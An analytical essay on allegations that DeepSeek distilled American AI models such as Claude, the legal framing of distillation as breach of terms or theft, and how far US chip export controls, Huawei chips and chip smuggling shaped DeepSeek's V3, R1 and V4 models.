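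Anthropic's post is the most detailed public description of what DeepSeek wanted. Some prompts asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce the kind of worked example that reasoning models learn from. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. A third type asked it to answer politically sensitive questions in ways censors would accept, probably so that DeepSeek could train its own models to avoid those subjects. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attribution and had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

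I give that claim considerable weight, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It also did not say when the exchanges took place, so they may be unrelated to V3 or R1. The exchanges involved Claude, not OpenAI's models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and used the same post to argue for limits on chip exports.

The FT broke the next story on 23 April 2026, as Reuters' *White House accuses China of industrial-scale theft of AI technology, FT reports* (2026) acknowledged. The FT's report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *White House accuses China of ‘industrial-scale’ theft of AI technology*, opened by saying that the White House had accused China of stealing American labs' intellectual property. In the sentence the FT quoted, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American systems,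 without naming a company or accusing the Chinese state. As in January 2025, the FT put the strongest claim first and the more careful wording later. China called the accusations "pure slander", according to The American Conservative's *U.S. Accuses China of ‘Industrial-Scale’ AI theft*.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its V3 and R1 models. This contradicts DeepSeek's account. To support their claim, the agencies listed the skills DeepSeek had sought and the American models it had used, but they gave no number of exchanges for DeepSeek, no sample prompts and no account records. Their figures of "billions of tokens" and "millions of exchanges" cover six Chinese companies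 together.

The models' release dates also conflict with the agencies' claim that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the 12 came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 that February, for example, and xAI released Grok 4 in July. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, after the period the agencies gave. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the original V3 and R1.

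The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May under the same names. That would explain some of the list but not the models from August and September. It would also mean much of the advisory is not about the models that alarmed investors in January. The agencies may well have better evidence that they cannot publish. But their advisory should not count as fully independent confirmation of the companies' claims, because Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities.

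Chinese critics have focused on American motives. An analysis from Fudan University described the campaign against distillation as "a new round of technology controls" that reveals American unease about China's open models. Qian, an analyst quoted by ASIS International, a security industry association, said that such beliefs shape US policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Both may be right about the politics, but neither addresses Anthropic's claim that it traced accounts to DeepSeek's researchers.

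### How much could it have helped?

Anthropic wrote that the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The three agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, treated it as now clear that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Neither Anthropic nor the agencies supported their claims with a measurement of how much DeepSeek had gained.

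R1's training record suggests that OpenAI's worked examples contributed little to its mathematical ability. R1-Zero, the experimental version, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 in a training stage that used only rewards, with no solutions to imitate. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, so even if DeepSeek secretly used OpenAI's answers in the later stages, they would account for only about two points. OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected the most useful working.

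Imitation could have mattered more for ordinary conversation. On ArenaHard, a test in which another model rates answers to general requests, R1-Zero scored 53.6 and the finished R1 scored 92.3. That gain came from the later stages, when DeepSeek added supervised examples and rewards for helpfulness. OpenAI's outputs may also have improved V3's base model before any of this training began, either accidentally through web data or on purpose.

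The only published figure for DeepSeek is Anthropic's count of 150,000 exchanges, less than a fifth of the number of examples in R1's supervised set. If the exchanges were as long as the average example in that set, about 5,400 tokens, they would total roughly 800 million tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 18,000 times as many. But developers can change a model's behaviour with very little data, and DeepSeek started R1's training with only thousands of worked examples. The exchanges therefore look more like targeted help with particular skills than wholesale copying. The figure covers only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected.

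Kratsios himself said the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model also suggests this, although DeepSeek expected that adding reward training could substantially improve a distilled model of this kind. I think distillation probably saved DeepSeek time and some research costs in post-training. It does little to explain the $5.6 million figure, because that was almost entirely for chip time in pre-training.

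### Breach of terms, or theft?

If DeepSeek's staff used OpenAI's service to gather training data for a competing model, they broke its terms, and OpenAI could close their accounts or sue for breach of contract. Theft would be harder to prove. US copyright law protects works by human authors, so a claim over a chatbot's answers would be weak. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps confidential, but OpenAI sells its model's answers to the public. A trade secret claim would be stronger for reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. Opening accounts under false names might break other laws, however the answers were used.

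Many accounts overlook these differences. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, described OpenAI's memo as an allegation of stealing. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three labs of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic had cited its terms of service and regional restrictions. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that the US government was accusing Chinese companies of distilling models "illegally", although the agencies' summary refers to violations of terms of use.

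The word "theft" is awkward for OpenAI because the company trained its own models on other people's work without permission or payment. 404 Media raised this objection in the headline *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole*. OpenAI has defended training on such work as fair use, an exception in US copyright law. If learning from a novelist's published text is lawful, it is difficult to argue that learning from a chatbot's answers is theft. OpenAI can reply that its customers agree to its terms, whereas most authors on the web never had a contract with OpenAI. That legal distinction is reasonable, though I doubt it would satisfy those authors.

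When the administration accused Moonshot in July 2026 of copying Anthropic's Fable model, Kratsios praised "legitimate" distillation for its role in open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The technique is the same in both cases, so his distinction depends on scale, secrecy and purpose. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April would have the government list those responsible for such extraction and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The US could then punish a company like DeepSeek without OpenAI first winning a theft claim in court.

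## Have US chip export controls held China back in AI?

US chip controls have probably slowed Chinese AI companies, mainly by limiting their computing power, but those companies have still released models within months of the best American ones. Nobody knows how much further China would have got without the controls. The US government has also changed the rules several times, and Chinese companies have found ways around them, some legal and some apparently illegal.

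### From the H800 to the H20

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its first broad limits on selling AI chips to China in October 2022. According to CSIS, they covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both total processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. Interconnect speed matters because developers spread a training run over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results.

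Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by reducing the interconnect speed of the A100 and H100 while keeping their processing power. It blew tiny fuses on finished A100 chips and slightly re-engineered the H100. DeepSeek used the H800 for V3. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the interconnect speed fell from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second.

US officials had assumed that a new chip would take years to develop, which would leave Chinese buyers with an Nvidia model from 2017. Former officials told CSIS that the government had realised its mistake by December 2022, but it did not correct the rules until October 2023. In the year between, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips. DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally in that period, so V3 and R1 are weak evidence that tight controls fail.

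After the US tightened its export controls in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which has fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory. The chip suits inference better than training, because generating each token requires reading the model's parameters from memory again.

| Date | US decision | Result for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on processing power and interconnect speed | No A100 or H100, but legal sales of the A800 and H800 |
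| October 2023 | Limits on total performance and performance density | No A800 or H800, but legal sales of the H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | No H20 without a licence |
| August 2025 | Approval of H20 sales, with 15% of proceeds going to the US government | Legal H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing for the stronger H200 | Some licences, but stalled shipments |
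| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips through data centres in other countries | Less computing power from abroad |

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters of H200 chips must show that shipments to China are at most half of those to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips.

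Beijing caused part of the shortage itself. It raised security concerns about the H20 after Washington approved it. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Beijing also withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. Beijing has urged companies to buy Chinese chips instead. In November 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

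### Did scarcity make DeepSeek better?

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in an FT opinion article in January 2025 that the controls had backfired, calling China's efficiency gains "a direct response to the escalating export restrictions". The FT's analysis in The Irish Times made the point more cautiously, suggesting that the controls "may have contributed" to DeepSeek's breakthrough. Tilly Zhang of Gavekal Dragonomics, who saw better software as a partial answer to the controls, wrote there that the race was now also about who puts chips "to best use".

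The engineering supports part of Angela Zhang's argument. Many of V3's design improvements suit chips with a slow interconnect, which was the H800's main weakness. DeepSeek was still working on this problem more than a year later. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the paper on its next main model, describes a way to transfer data while the chips are calculating, so they spend less time waiting. This made ordinary inference run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good alternatives did, and it lets DeepSeek tolerate slower connections.

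CSIS replied that American and Chinese companies were already pursuing efficiency before the controls, because it saves them a lot of money. It added that Nvidia was selling every chip it could obtain, so sending chips to China would have left fewer for its other customers, mostly American. Liang said in July 2024 that DeepSeek did not lack money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Angela Zhang's argument seems to me to explain the kind of research DeepSeek did better than it explains why DeepSeek succeeded.

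Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that chips would still decide who leads. He expected AI that outperforms almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and thought it could arrive in 2026 or 2027. In his view, the controls could never have prevented a model like V3, which needed only a few thousand chips, but they could keep China from getting millions. He thought this would give the US and its allies a lead, at least for a time, whereas China would be their equal if it got millions of chips.

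He also saw DeepSeek's mixed collection of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since without them the company would probably have had only the best chips. That is reasonable, but it shows only that the controls made DeepSeek's hardware worse, not how much worse they made its models.

### The FT's reports on Huawei and V4

In August 2025, the FT reported on a more direct test of whether China could manage without Nvidia. Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success, according to three unnamed sources cited by the FT (insideHPC, *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*, 2025). DeepSeek then had persistent technical problems while training its next model, R2. The team could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to The Decoder's summary of the FT report. DeepSeek, which had planned to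 launch R2 in May, went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

Training is much harder to move to unfamiliar chips than inference is. Thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks, and one fault or small numerical error can spoil the whole run. In inference, a company can divide customers' questions among small groups of chips, so a failure affects only a few answers.

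If the FT's sources were right, the episode shows that Huawei's chips were not ready. It is weaker evidence that the US controls caused the delay. DeepSeek evidently still had access to working Nvidia chips, and it lost time because Chinese officials wanted it to use Huawei's.

The FT's next forecast was less accurate. In late February 2026 it reported that V4 would come the following week and would generate text, images and video. It also said DeepSeek had worked with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon to make V4 run well on their hardware, according to TechNode. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, about eight weeks later, and only as a preview. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said the model does not support images or video (Baptista, Wang and Che, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*).

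The FT was right about Huawei. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek worked closely with the company to get V4 running on Ascend chips, and that Huawei promised "full support". But the FT gave the wrong date and reported two features that V4 did not have, though its sources may have described DeepSeek's plans accurately before the plans changed.

### What V4 shows about DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek disclosed which chips it used for V3, but not which it used to train V4. Baptista and colleagues report that Huawei said its chips were used for some of the training. Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that US officials have said DeepSeek used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the US bans from sale to China. Both claims could be true, since a developer can use different chips for different stages.

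The Information had made a similar allegation in December 2025, reporting that DeepSeek was building its new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia said at the time that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek did not respond.

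DeepSeek's silence about V4's training fits the allegation, because naming banned chips would mean admitting that someone had broken US law. But DeepSeek might also stay silent if it had rented chips abroad, or if it did not want to reveal how little of the training it had done on Huawei's chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett was still saying that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. That would be strangely tentative if the government already had proof about V4. The allegation is plausible, but the public evidence does not settle it.

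V4's size gives a rough idea of how much computing DeepSeek had. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The rule that Epoch AI applied to V3 gives:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about three times V3's total, and DeepSeek released V4 sixteen months after V3. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year, which would mean nearly eightfold over sixteen months. DeepSeek may have preferred a smaller run, and the rule leaves out reward training, so this is only weak evidence of a shortage.

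DeepSeek's engineers did make their models much more efficient. When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2, and a tenth as much memory to keep track of what it has read. The smaller version, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters, about a third as many as V3.2, yet its base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests. These gains are good evidence for Tilly Zhang's point about software.

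Better software reduced DeepSeek's need for chips but did not remove it. Some abilities still depended on model size. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, the base models of V3.2 and V4-Flash scored 28.3% and 30.1%, while V4-Pro's scored 55.2%. V4-Flash could roughly match V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, but only by writing more reasoning, which uses more chip time for each answer.

According to McGuire, DeepSeek admitted that it could not offer V4-Pro to most customers because it lacked the chips. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people who said Liang has told investors that training on Chinese chips is a major priority and that Huawei could begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. But supply may not keep up. In November 2026 a Maybank analyst told Kok and colleagues that buyers like DeepSeek were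 waiting more than a year for the latest chips, and that China's top chipmaker, SMIC, was already running at 98% of capacity.

### A better model or a more popular one?

McGuire, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded that the controls were working. He wrote that V4 was about as good as American models released roughly six months earlier and cost more than its Chinese rivals, and that DeepSeek could not serve it widely. He thought the controls had helped give the US a seven-month lead, and that closing the loopholes could extend it to years. The chip shortage is the best evidence for his view, because the controls are meant to create one. His forecast of a longer lead is less certain, because it depends on how quickly Huawei improves.

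His colleague Michael Horowitz agreed that American models were better but thought the competition over adoption mattered more. V4 was at least four times cheaper than its American competitors, and anyone could download it. Horowitz argued that many countries, especially poorer ones, need an affordable model that is good enough more than they need the best one. Chinese models already had more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face.

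Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one organisation can download a model many times and another can download it and never run it. The comparison also leaves out most of the leading American models, which people use online and cannot download. Baptista and colleagues note that many Western and some Asian governments have banned their officials from using DeepSeek because of concerns about data privacy.

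Still, Horowitz's argument shows a weakness in McGuire's claim that V4's price was irrelevant if DeepSeek could not serve large numbers of people. A company outside China can download V4 and run it on its own Nvidia chips, or pay a local data centre to do so. DeepSeek's shortage therefore limits its own sales much more than it limits the spread of its models.

### How far behind is China?

DeepSeek estimated in its V4 paper that it trailed the frontier by about three to six months in reasoning, where V4-Pro fell slightly short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. McGuire quoted the estimate as if it covered the whole model.

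By December 2026 DeepSeek no longer had the best Chinese open-weight model. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found a wider gap in cybersecurity. Raschka used general benchmark scores rather than a single field, so the two results are compatible. Both fit Helen Toner's description of DeepSeek as a fast follower, and neither shows a Chinese company advancing the frontier.

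They also cannot show what the controls caused, because we can't observe how China would have done without them. CSIS thought it entirely possible that China would already be ahead. But Huawei would have had fewer customers and less support without the controls. Distillation may have helped Chinese labs make up for some of the chips they lacked, so the controls could have had a large effect even if the gap is small.

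A six-month gap also means a bigger difference in ability when American labs are improving faster. McGuire suspected they were, as they used AI to develop their next models. The best model is only part of what a country gets from its chips. A company with few chips can concentrate on one excellent model and then be unable to serve its customers. DeepSeek had to stop new sign-ups after R1 became popular. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of computing capacity was far more likely.

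Until recently, Chinese companies could also use chips they could not buy at home by renting them in overseas data centres. The controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", as the investor Stephen Wu put it in the China Money Network article. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimated that overseas data centres supplied about 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the overseas capacity available to them at the equivalent of a million H100s at the end of 2026, and expected 2.8 million a year later. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies had access to more than three million H100-equivalents at home and abroad. That total is in the "millions" that Amodei hoped to deny China, though it is shared among many companies.

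Some Chinese companies also ran chips abroad through their own subsidiaries. BIS issued guidance against this in May 2026. By then, hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked businesses, according to an industry source cited in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. In mid-November, BIS also issued a rule on renting. Data centres outside the US now need a licence to rent significant computing power to Chinese clients (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

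Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba warned that it might have to change its plans for data centres. I find these statements more persuasive than most claims about the controls, because companies have little to gain from telling shareholders that their plans are in trouble. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expected the tighter limits to reduce access in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips.

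A CNBC report cited by Tao suggested the gap could widen in 2027. If it does, the timing would be better evidence about the controls than any single measurement of the gap, though American efforts to prevent distillation could also explain the widening.

### Military use and shared safety rules

The FT's long analysis raised two concerns about a close race. Amodei warned that China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses of AI, which, together with its industrial base, could give it "a commanding lead on the global stage". The US government has also cited military use as a reason for the controls. But a model a few months behind the best may be good enough for many military purposes, so a short lead would offer limited protection.

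Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advises OpenAI's Sam Altman, was more concerned with agreeing on safety. He chairs the US-China AI Dialogue, a forum set up by the late US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, which was about to discuss a common safety structure for AI. He expected laws to differ between countries, but wanted AI systems everywhere to understand human values and respect the choices of the societies that use them. He called building the means to do this "an urgent task".

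Tighter controls might ease Amodei's worry but make Mundie's task harder, since China has less reason to cooperate with a government that is trying to slow it down. A longer American lead would not remove the need for an agreement, because people worldwide can download and run Chinese models.
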